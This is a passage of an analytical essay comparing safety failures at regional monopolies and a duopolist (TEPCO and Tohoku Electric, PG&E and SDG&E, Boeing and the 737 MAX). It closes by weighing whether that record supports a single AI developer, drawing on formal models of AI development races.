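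TEPCO may have worried more about a shutdown than about the cost of building tsunami protection. In October 2012 it admitted that it had played down the tsunami risk for fear of the financial and regulatory costs, according to *Japan's TEPCO admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012). Managers feared that if they conceded the plant needed protection, they would have to shut it down until the protection was ready. With Kashiwazaki-Kariwa already idle, that would have been very expensive.

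### The accident and the inquiry

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake sent tsunami waves of 13 to 15 metres over the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The flood disabled the emergency generators that powered the cooling systems, and the cores of the three operating reactors melted. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings. About 150,000 people left their homes. Radiation killed nobody at the time, though the government has since attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to it. The evacuation contributed to many deaths among the old and sick.

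The regulator did not know of the 15.7-metre estimate for most of the time TEPCO had it. *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11* reports that the company told a NISA official in September 2009 that waves above 6 metres were possible, and that he did not ask the company to act. TEPCO handed over the 2008 results in writing on 7 March 2011.

Parliament set up its own inquiry, which could demand documents. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the inquiry reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture. Its best evidence concerned the loss of all electric power, which destroyed the reactors. In the early 1990s a government safety commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long blackout, and it asked the utilities to draft the reasons why this was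 unnecessary. The inquiry also found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off the power.

NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two. Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown* distinguishes capture from two other causes of regulatory failure, a lack of resources and a lack of expertise, and NISA seems to have suffered from all three. Officials who could not check a tsunami calculation had to trust the company that made it. Other investigations reached conclusions similar to the inquiry's. *Lessons From Fukushima* compared four investigations and found that they mostly agreed on weak oversight and the lack of a safety culture, though TEPCO's own report differed on some points.

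Okuyama describes a further problem that an independent inquiry pointed to in 2012. The government made nuclear power a national policy but left private companies to carry it out, so a utility could always answer that it had met the government's standards.

### Onagawa

Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was about 70 kilometres from the epicentre, and Fukushima Daiichi was almost 180. The tsunami was more than 13 metres high at both, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *IAEA*. The Japan Times' *Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants* (2014) notes that the two plants also had similar reactors and the same regulatory regime.

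The difference lay mainly in the height of the ground. Tohoku Electric's first surveys suggested that tsunamis in the area averaged about 3 metres, close to TEPCO's figure, but the company built at 14.7 metres. TEPCO had a natural 35-metre bluff at Fukushima. In 1967 it dug away 25 metres of the bluff to make equipment easier to move and to save construction costs, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) describes. TEPCO also wanted to set the buildings on firm rock.

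Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of Tohoku Electric, had much to do with the choice of a 14.8-metre site at Onagawa. He insisted on that height, according to *'Sense of duty' prevented another Fukushima nuclear disaster*, while many colleagues thought 12 metres enough. The earthquake lowered the coast by about a metre, so the plant stood 13.8 metres above the sea when a 13-metre wave arrived. On a 12-metre site the water would have been two metres deep.

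The margin was also narrow in other ways. The earthquake cut four of the five power lines to the plant. *Successful Cold Shutdown of Onagawa* (Obonai, Watanabe and Hirata, 2014) reports that a heavy oil tank toppled, switchgear short-circuited and water flooded part of a reactor auxiliary building. All three reactors still shut down safely and released no radioactivity. Afterwards, several hundred local people who had lost their homes sheltered at the plant.

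The contrast between Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi supports only limited conclusions. Onagawa lies near a stretch of coast where tsunamis killed thousands in 1896 and 1933, so its builders had more reason to worry about them. Tohoku Electric had its headquarters in the region and sold its electricity there, whereas Fukushima Daiichi sent its power to Tokyo and the people living near it were not TEPCO customers. *Nuclear Safety Culture in TEPCO and Tohoku Electric Power Company* (2014) attributes the contrast to culture, but anyone who starts from one success and one disaster will explain them by the companies' merits and faults.

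Two other plants complicate this account. TEPCO also owned Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres south of Daiichi. The tsunami flooded part of it, but one outside power line survived and the staff brought all four reactors under control. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations judged in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) that Daini's crews had checked that a new supply of cooling water worked before giving up the old one, while at Daiichi's reactor 3 the supply stopped for more than six hours. It judged that the easier conditions at Daini did not fully excuse the interruption at Daiichi. Further south, at Tokai, the Japan Atomic Power Company had recently raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres. The tsunami there reached about 5.4 metres, and two of the three pumps for the emergency generators kept working.

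### Who paid for Fukushima

On paper, Japanese law was harsher on operators than the American Price-Anderson Act. It made the operator liable without limit, regardless of fault, unless an exceptionally grave natural disaster caused the accident. The government refused to apply that exception to Fukushima. But insurance covered only 120 billion yen per site, and TEPCO could not have paid the rest.

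The state therefore set up a fund in 2011 that advances money for compensation, and in July 2012 it put 1 trillion yen into TEPCO and took a majority of the voting rights. It has raised the limit on its advances several times, to 15.4 trillion yen. TEPCO has to repay the advances over decades, with help from annual contributions by all the nuclear utilities, including Tohoku Electric. Shareholders kept their shares, which lost most of their value, and bondholders lost nothing. This is a soft budget constraint, although the government had few other choices because some 45 million people depended on one supplier.

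The courts have not convicted any TEPCO managers over the Fukushima accident. Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, but citizens' panels forced a trial of three former executives. A court acquitted them in 2019. Terra Daily reports that Japan's top court made the acquittal of two of them final in March 2025, and that the third had died.

Shareholders sued on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, far more than they could pay. The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025, ruling that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami (Taipei Times, 2025). One plaintiff told Arab News Japan that she would take the case to the Supreme Court.

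The state has escaped liability too. According to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, the Supreme Court held in June 2022 that there would still have been a substantial possibility of an accident even if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act. The judges reasoned that TEPCO would have built a wall to suit the 2008 calculation, but the real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction. Experts said the court had avoided the main issues (Stars and Stripes, 2022). One of the four judges dissented, arguing that watertight doors and rooms would also have been an obvious precaution. His argument has some support from the plant itself, where one emergency generator on higher ground kept running and saved the fifth and sixth reactors.

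### Restarts

Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is independent of the economy ministry. Every reactor needed the NRA's approval to restart. Tohoku Electric restarted Onagawa's second reactor in October 2024, behind a new 29-metre-high wall.

In 2021 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority barred TEPCO from running the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because an employee had used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room and the company had left broken intruder alarms unrepaired. The ban lasted until December 2023. TEPCO restarted the plant's sixth reactor on 21 January 2026, stopped it the next day because of an alarm in the control rod system, and started it again in February. Stopping was the right response, but it may also have reflected the close scrutiny TEPCO was under.

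The new regulator hasn't ended the old habits everywhere. In January 2026 Chubu Electric, the monopoly for the Nagoya region, admitted that it might have selected data to understate the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant. The NRA suspended its review of the plant.

### The San Bruno explosion

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) sells gas and electricity to about 16 million people in northern and central California. The California Public Utilities Commission bases most of its prices on a forecast of its costs for the next few years, plus a return on its assets. The company doesn't have to follow the forecast, and if it does less maintenance than customers have paid for, it keeps the unspent money, at least until the next review.

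On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline exploded under a suburban street in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. PG&E took 95 minutes to shut off the gas. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the pipe had a badly made weld that dated from its installation in 1956. PG&E had recorded that section as seamless pipe, which has no such weld, and had inspected the line with a cheaper method that could not detect bad welds. The board also blamed regulators, who had let pipelines of that age keep operating without a pressure test that would probably have exposed the defect.

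An audit for the commission found that from the late 1990s to 2010 PG&E spent over $100 million less on its gas pipelines than it had collected from customers for them. Over roughly the same years, its gas transmission business earned $430 million more than the commission had intended. A later audit found that between 2007 and 2016 PG&E also spent about $123 million less on burying power lines than customers had paid for that work. Although a utility may have good reasons to move money from one job to another, PG&E moved it away from safety work for years, and the commission noticed only after people had died.

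### The commission's private dealings

Emails made public in 2014 showed close ties between PG&E and its regulator, the state utilities commission. PG&E executives had privately lobbied the commission to choose a judge they preferred for a case on how much customers would pay for the gas system. Michael Peevey, the commission's president from 2002 to 2014, had earlier been president of Southern California Edison, another regulated utility. According to a PG&E executive's account of a private dinner in 2010, Peevey urged the company to give more than $1 million to a political campaign he supported. PG&E dismissed three executives. Peevey left when his term ended, and state and federal investigators never charged him. In 2018 PG&E agreed to penalties of $97.5 million over the private contacts.

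The emails are unusually direct evidence of regulatory capture, but they don't show that the dealings caused the explosion, since the pipe had been defective for half a century. The commission was also still capable of punishing PG&E. In April 2015, under a new president, it imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on the company's shareholders, the largest in its history and about sixteen times what the company had saved on pipeline work.

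In August 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of five violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the investigation. Prosecutors charged no individuals. They had sought a fine of up to $562 million but withdrew the request. The judge imposed the maximum remaining fine, $3 million, with five years of probation and an outside monitor.

### The Camp Fire

PG&E was still on probation when a worn iron hook broke on a transmission tower in the Sierra Nevada foothills on 8 November 2018. The hook was almost a hundred years old and had cost 56 cents. A live wire fell, and its sparks started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and nearly 19,000 buildings. Eighty-five people died, more than in any other wildfire in California's history.

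Prosecutors in Butte County found that PG&E had cut back its inspections of the line, and that nobody had climbed the tower to inspect it since at least 2001. In 2013 the company told federal regulators, who set prices for long-distance lines, that it planned to replace many of the line's towers, wires and fittings, but it then put the work off year after year. William Alsup, the judge overseeing its probation, said that PG&E had paid $4.5 billion in dividends over five years while its spending on tree trimming fell behind.

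In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. The fine was about $3.5 million, or roughly $41,000 for each death in the indictment. When the company's five-year probation ended in January 2022, Alsup said that it had caused at least 31 wildfires during that time, killing 113 people, and that it remained a menace to California.

| | Deaths | Criminal fine | Cost the commission left with shareholders |
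|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego Gas and Electric, 2007 fires | 2 | none | $379 million |
| PG&E, San Bruno, 2010 | 8 | $3 million | $1.6 billion |
| PG&E, Camp Fire, 2018 | 85 | $3.5 million | $1.9 billion, including the 2017 fires |

The criminal fines were trivial for a company with yearly revenue of about $17 billion, and a corporation can't go to prison. The commission's penalties cost the company more, and damage claims cost it the most.

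### Bankruptcy and the wildfire fund

California courts make a utility pay for property that its equipment burns, even if the utility was not negligent. PG&E faced claims of more than $30 billion from the fires of 2017 and 2018, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It had also gone bankrupt after the state's electricity crisis in 2001, and it kept supplying electricity during both bankruptcies.

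PG&E left bankruptcy in July 2020 after promising $25.5 billion to fire victims, insurers and local governments. About half of the victims' $13.5 billion came in PG&E shares, so people whose houses had burned down because of the company's neglect now depended on its share price for part of their compensation. Existing shareholders lost most of their money, and the chief executive and most of the board had left. The commission adopted a series of steps that could end with PG&E losing its licence, but nobody had explained who would run the grid if that happened. The company entered the first step in 2021 and left it in late 2022.

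In 2019 the state created a $21 billion fund for claims from future fires, half from the shareholders of the three big private utilities and half from customers through a charge on their bills. A utility must repay what it draws only if it acted imprudently, and then only up to a limit tied to the size of its business. To be presumed prudent, it needs a safety certificate from the state each year. PG&E supplies 64.2 per cent of the shareholders' half and San Diego Gas and Electric 4.3 per cent. The split partly reflects the danger of each company's territory and its safety record, whereas the Price-Anderson Act charges every reactor the same amount.

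In January 2025 the Eaton Fire near Los Angeles, which a Southern California Edison line may have started, killed 19 people and threatened to use up the fund. That September the state agreed to add $18 billion, again half from customers.

Since the Camp Fire, PG&E has cut off power in dangerous winds and set its lines to switch off within a fraction of a second if something touches them. By its own figures, the faster settings reduced the number of fires its lines started by about two thirds. It is also burying thousands of miles of wire, and the cost has helped make its electricity some of the most expensive in the country.

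### San Diego Gas and Electric

San Diego Gas and Electric (SDG&E) is also a private monopoly regulated by the same commission. In October 2007 its power lines started three fires that killed two people and destroyed more than 1,300 homes. Claims came to about $2.4 billion. Insurance and payments from other companies covered most of it, and SDG&E asked the commission to let it charge customers the remaining $379 million. The commission refused in 2017 because it found that the company had not managed its lines prudently.

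By then SDG&E had been rebuilding its system for a decade. It hired meteorologists, installed well over a hundred weather stations, replaced wooden poles with steel in the back country, and worked out which circuits to switch off when the wind rose. In 2009 the commission rejected its first plan for such shut-offs, partly because people without electricity lose their water pumps and telephones, but it allowed them in 2012. SDG&E says its equipment has not started a major wildfire since 2007.

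SDG&E's record alone is weak evidence. PG&E's equipment started deadly fires in four of the years from 2008 to 2025 (2015, 2017, 2018 and 2020). SDG&E has about a tenth as much overhead line, so at the same risk per mile the expected number of such years would be 0.4, and the chance of having none would be about two thirds. Its small territory is also easier to monitor, and most of its wires are underground. SDG&E's measures are better evidence than the count of fires, because the other Californian utilities, including PG&E, later copied them.

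The refusal to let SDG&E recover $379 million did not reform the company either, since it did most of the work before then, when it still expected to get the money back. Perhaps the 2007 fires or its insurers frightened its managers. But PG&E also had a disaster to learn from, and after the San Bruno explosion it spent heavily on its gas pipelines while its power lines decayed.

### Neighbours under the same rules

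TEPCO and Tohoku Electric were both regional monopolies with the same regulator and pricing formula, and so were PG&E and SDG&E. Safety records differed greatly within each pair, so regional monopoly alone did not determine how safe a utility was. Cases chosen for their disasters can't show how often monopolies neglect safety, but these do show that a monopoly can build on a site 5 metres higher than another utility's, as Tohoku did, or let 17 years pass without anyone climbing a line, as PG&E did.

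A regulator can at least compare several regional monopolies with one another, but neither regulator made much use of this. NISA never asked why one utility had built its plant almost 15 metres above sea level and another had built at 10. The California commission began mapping fire danger after the San Diego fires but did not finish the map until January 2018, and it did not extend its rules on power shut-offs to all the private utilities until that July. Four months later, PG&E warned customers around Paradise that it might cut their power because of the wind, then decided against it, though the shut-off would not have included the line with the broken hook.

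## Boeing, the McDonnell Douglas merger and the 737 MAX

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Some critics blame Boeing's rush to catch up with Airbus, its only large rival. Others blame the merger with McDonnell Douglas, which left Boeing without an American rival, or managers who put finance before engineering. The crashes would be evidence that competition can harm safety if the first explanation is right, and that it can improve safety if the second is.

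### The 1997 merger

In August 1997 Boeing, the largest maker of passenger jets, bought McDonnell Douglas, the third largest. The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, put Boeing's share of sales at roughly 60 per cent. Airbus had about a third, according to *Lina Khan's Defective Critique of Boeing as "National Champion"*, an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. If McDonnell Douglas had the remaining 7 per cent, the merger raised the HHI of an already highly concentrated market from about 4,700 to about 5,600.

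The commission allowed the merger because it thought McDonnell Douglas no longer had any influence as a competitor, and nearly all of the more than forty airlines its staff interviewed agreed. McDonnell Douglas had invested less than its rivals for decades, and its models did not share cockpits or engines, so an airline that bought several of them saved little on training and spare parts. The commission denied that it wanted to create a "national champion", a single strong American firm to take on foreign rivals. It was more concerned about the twenty-year exclusive contracts that Boeing had signed with three airlines, which Boeing later gave up to satisfy European regulators.

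### The A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its existing narrow-body jet with new engines that were expected to be up to 15 per cent more fuel-efficient. Fuel made up 15 to 20 per cent of an airline's spending, so the new engines could cut total costs by 2 or 3 per cent.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes how Boeing, which had been considering an entirely new aircraft, decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. In January 2011 the head of its airliner division told employees that he doubted the company would do so. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 jets from Airbus and committed to 200 from Boeing,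 half of them 737s with new engines. Boeing formally launched that model, the MAX, in August. An analyst estimated at the time that introducing new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion.

The MAX took more than five years to reach certification in March 2017, but Boeing rushed work within the programme. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room for milestones such as the first flight. In 2012 they cut testing of the aircraft's electronics by 2,000 hours. *Boeing 737 MAX*, a case study by the Stanford business researchers Larcker and Tayan, reports that engineers produced drawings at about twice the normal pace.

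Boeing also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had firm orders for 200 aircraft and options on 191 more, so such a requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

### MCAS

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wing. In some conditions this tended to push the nose up, and if the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage indicated too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the small wing at the tail to push the nose down.

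The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software would push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and could do it again after the pilots had corrected it.

Boeing had evidence that MCAS could be dangerous. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016 managers, including the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a change that let MCAS move the tail further at low speeds, and Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures. Teal told the House committee that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

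Hours after that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the newly approved change. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps, but the company had wanted to keep MCAS inconspicuous since at least 2013. According to the minutes of a meeting that June, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

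The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but on more than 80 per cent of the aircraft the alert did not work. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell airlines until after the first crash.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to switch off the electric motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

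Indonesia's investigators criticised the aircraft's design and Boeing's assumptions about pilots, but also the crew and the airline's maintenance. A workshop in Florida had wrongly calibrated the second-hand sensor, and the airline could not prove that its mechanic had tested it.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The crew knew about MCAS and switched off the motor that was moving the tail, but they could not move the tail by hand against the force of the air. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. American investigators agreed about its role but thought that a bird had probably damaged the sensor and that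 the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's actions.

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March. The aircraft did not carry passengers again until December 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and activates only once per event, and pilots must train in a simulator.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The MAX is the best-known failure of delegation. Boeing employees checked much of the design for the FAA, including MCAS. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they complained about it. The House committee documented four instances in the MAX programme in which such employees failed to represent the FAA's interests. At least four of these employees knew about the ten-second simulator test and did not report it, though no rule required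 Boeing to disclose it.

The FAA had weaknesses of its own. Its offices did not share what they knew about MCAS, and 43 per cent of the safety staff who answered an internal survey thought the agency delegated too much. Managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The committee called this regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote its report, so the verdicts warrant some caution, but the staff drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

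More inspectors might not have caught the fault, because the rules were lenient. Boeing certified the MAX as a modification of the 1967 aircraft, despite listing 201 significant changes from the previous model. A draft FAA review in early 2019 found that MCAS complied with the regulations. In 2020 Congress required companies to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say in which company employees may act on its behalf.

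### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Boeing factory workers had opened the panel during a repair and closed it without the bolts, and nobody had recorded the work. In 2025 the board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and criticised the FAA for failing to catch repeated problems with unrecorded work. By then the FAA had limited Boeing to 38 new 737s a month.

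### Three explanations

In *Economics of a Tragedy*, Morefield traces the crashes to the rivalry between Boeing and Airbus in a two-firm market. In 2011 Boeing abandoned its plan for a new aircraft within months of the threat from American Airlines. It then discouraged anything that would make the MAX look new, because it wanted to avoid simulator training. In 2013, for example, managers rejected a backup airspeed system partly for that reason.

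Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, drew the opposite lesson in a speech on 13 March 2024. She argued that the 1997 merger had made Boeing a national champion without domestic competition, and that the company then slowed innovation, let quality decline, treated skilled workers as a cost and became too big to fail. ITIF replies that McDonnell Douglas was already finished as an airliner maker and that Boeing never lacked competition. Airbus doubled its market share in the decade before the merger, from 16 per cent to a third, and kept gaining afterwards.

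ITIF is more convincing than Khan on competition for airlines' orders, but Khan's case is stronger on regulation. After 1997 the FAA had only one American maker of large jets to oversee, and nobody else in the country could supply comparable expertise or a competing design.

*Dynamic efficiencies of the 1997 Boeing-McDonnell Douglas merger* (An and Zhao, 2019) found that in the five years after the merger, prices of medium-sized wide-body jets, the only wide-body class McDonnell Douglas still made, fell by about $4.5 million a year more than those of other aircraft. An and Zhao propose that prices fell because Boeing closed the rival production line and built more of its own jets, and a company's cost of building a model falls as it builds more of them. They estimate that buyers gained up to $5.14 billion, whereas a model that ignored this learning would have predicted a loss of $0.92 billion.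 The study does not measure safety, and it offers little evidence about the 737's market, since prices of narrow-body jets rose in the same years.

Peter Robison's book *Flying Blind* (2021) argues for the third explanation, that managers from McDonnell Douglas brought the cost-cutting habits of defence contracting to a company of engineers. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and later ran Boeing, told a newspaper in 2004 that he had intended to make Boeing run like a business rather than a great engineering firm. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, away from the people who designed its airliners. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent about $60 billion on dividends and share buybacks, six times the 2011 estimate for developing a new aircraft. Larcker and Tayan add that the board had no safety committee and that the MAX's engineers reported to the heads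 of business units, not to the chief project engineer.

If this account is right, the merger mattered because of the managers it brought in, and it could have done the same harm in a market with ten firms. But much of the evidence comes from former employees who spoke after the crashes. Stonecipher also left six years before Boeing launched the MAX, and Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive when it was certified, was an engineer who had spent his career at the company.

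### Could airlines switch to Airbus?

Boeing still faced competition in 2011. American Airlines could buy from Airbus, and its order changed Boeing's plans within months. After the crashes, switching was much harder. Airbus had nearly 6,000 orders for the A320neo family when the MAX entered service and was delivering roughly 600 narrow-body jets a year, so a new customer might have waited about ten years. The Saudi airline flyadeal dropped a provisional order for up to 50 MAXs in July 2019 and chose Airbus. But a month earlier, while the MAX was still grounded, the owner of British Airways had signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them, and in 2025 Boeing won more net orders than Airbus.

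Boeing and Airbus therefore competed strongly on fuel consumption but weakly on safety. Airlines could compare fuel figures before ordering, but they could not choose Airbus to avoid MCAS because Boeing had not told them about the software. In the earlier model, a duopolist takes more care because an accident would send its customers to its rival. That model fits Boeing poorly because Airbus had no aircraft to spare.

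The crashes had still cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020. Avoiding simulator training had saved it about $244 million, according to its later settlement with the government. By those figures, the saving was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about 1.3 percentage points. Nobody at Boeing seems to have made that comparison, and the chief project engineer lacked the facts to make it. This supports the explanation that blames the management, since the threat of a large loss does not improve safety if the people in charge do not know the risk.

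### Airbus's record and Boeing's past

If rivalry alone caused the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's rival Airbus would probably have cut similar corners. Its A320neo entered service in January 2016 and had no comparable crash in its first ten years. This is weaker evidence against the rivalry explanation than it seems, because competitive pressure falls mainly on the company that is behind. Airbus was ahead, and the older A320 already stood high enough for larger engines.

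Airbus has had its own trouble with sensors and software. In 2009 an Air France A330 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the crew lost control. Airbus already knew of similar sensor failures on other flights. In October 2025 a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data, and within a month it told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft before flying them again. Airbus responded much faster than Boeing had in 2018, though it had seen the consequences of Boeing's delay.

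Boeing had safety problems before the merger. In 1991 and 1994 two 737s crashed in the United States, killing 157 people. American investigators eventually concluded that a jammed valve had probably turned the rudder the wrong way, after Boeing had argued for years that the pilots might be at fault. As with MCAS, one faulty component could overpower the crew. In October 1997 Boeing stopped its 737 and 747 production lines for about a month because it could not keep up with its orders. The merger had taken place only two months earlier, so McDonnell Douglas's managers are unlikely to have caused the stoppage.

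McDonnell Douglas had a similar disaster when the United States had three makers of large jets. It raced to develop the DC-10 while Lockheed was building a very similar aircraft. In 1972 a DC-10's cargo door blew off over Ontario, and the FAA accepted an informal promise of repairs instead of ordering them. In March 1974 a door of the same type blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died, the same number as in the two MAX crashes. Hurried design and deferential regulation could therefore occur even before Boeing absorbed its last American rival.

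Boeing's problems began before the A320neo. Its previous new aircraft, the 787, entered service in 2011, three years late, and regulators grounded it in 2013 after two battery failures. Investigators found faulty safety assumptions by Boeing and weak FAA oversight. Boeing designed the 787 in the 2000s, so the rush to match the A320neo can't explain its faults, although Boeing was competing with Airbus for wide-body orders too. That rush also doesn't explain the bolts missing from the Alaska Airlines jet in 2024, though pressure to deliver aircraft may.

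Rivalry best explains the timing of the MAX and the decision to hide MCAS, while poor management better explains the unheeded warnings and the faults in other aircraft. The evidence that the loss of competition for customers caused the decline is weak, but the FAA's reliance on one company may have made both problems harder to correct.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal fine of $243.6 million equalled what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. Prosecutors charged no executives and only one of the pilots,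 Mark Forkner, whom a jury acquitted in 2022. Muilenburg lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits.

The door plug blew out two days before the three-year deferred prosecution agreement ended. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, objecting to its limits on the court's role and to diversity considerations in the choice of an independent monitor. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department agreed to drop the case. Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the crash victims' families, and hire a compliance consultant of its own choosing. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to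 keep passengers safe, but that he had no power to block it. Some of the families asked an appeals court to revive the case.

Boeing's importance probably helped it avoid trial, but the evidence is indirect. A conviction could have barred it from defence contracts unless the government granted a waiver, and under their guidelines prosecutors are supposed to consider the harm a conviction would do to others. In March 2025 the government chose Boeing to build its next fighter jet, and that May President Trump announced a large order for its airliners during a visit to Qatar. The Justice Department, however, cited the risk of losing at trial and the immediate payments to the families as its reasons for dropping the case.

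The 2024 plea deal also shows that prosecutors were once willing to convict the only American maker of large jets, just as California prosecutors convicted PG&E while it kept supplying electricity. According to ITIF, Boeing declined the emergency money Congress set aside during the pandemic and raised capital privately. This weakens the claim that Boeing depended on government bailouts, though its lenders may have assumed the government would never let it fail.

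## Does the record transfer to a single AI developer?

Nobody has yet had a monopoly on advanced AI, so how a monopolist would behave has to be inferred from theory, the conduct of competing laboratories and other industries. The argument for a single developer has three premises: rivals make developers cut safety work, a single project would have no rivals, and the project would spend the time and money it saved on safety. Models of AI races mostly concern the effect of rivals. The accident record of other industries is most useful for judging whether a firm without rivals spends more on safety.

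### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins the race. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

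When none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes more likely by ε, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*), and no team can then do better by changing only its own safety level. If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

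When µ and *e* both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the chance rises to 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five, because the leader cuts safety when a rival is close behind.

Adding teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, with *e* at 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

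Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but their model is not evidence that a lone team would be careful. In the model, the only drawback of safety is that it sets a team back in the race, so a team without rivals chooses full safety. Real safety work also costs money and delays income, and a monopolist would still face both problems.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes this cost. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected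 value for them, because a rival's catastrophe would harm them anyway.

The policy conclusions do not simply favour monopoly. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then giving the rest more support, since firms in a small market may spend part of any extra resources on safety. The model also supports a public project that puts safety before speed, partly because private competitors would respond by becoming more cautious. A public project with no private competitors would not have that benefit.

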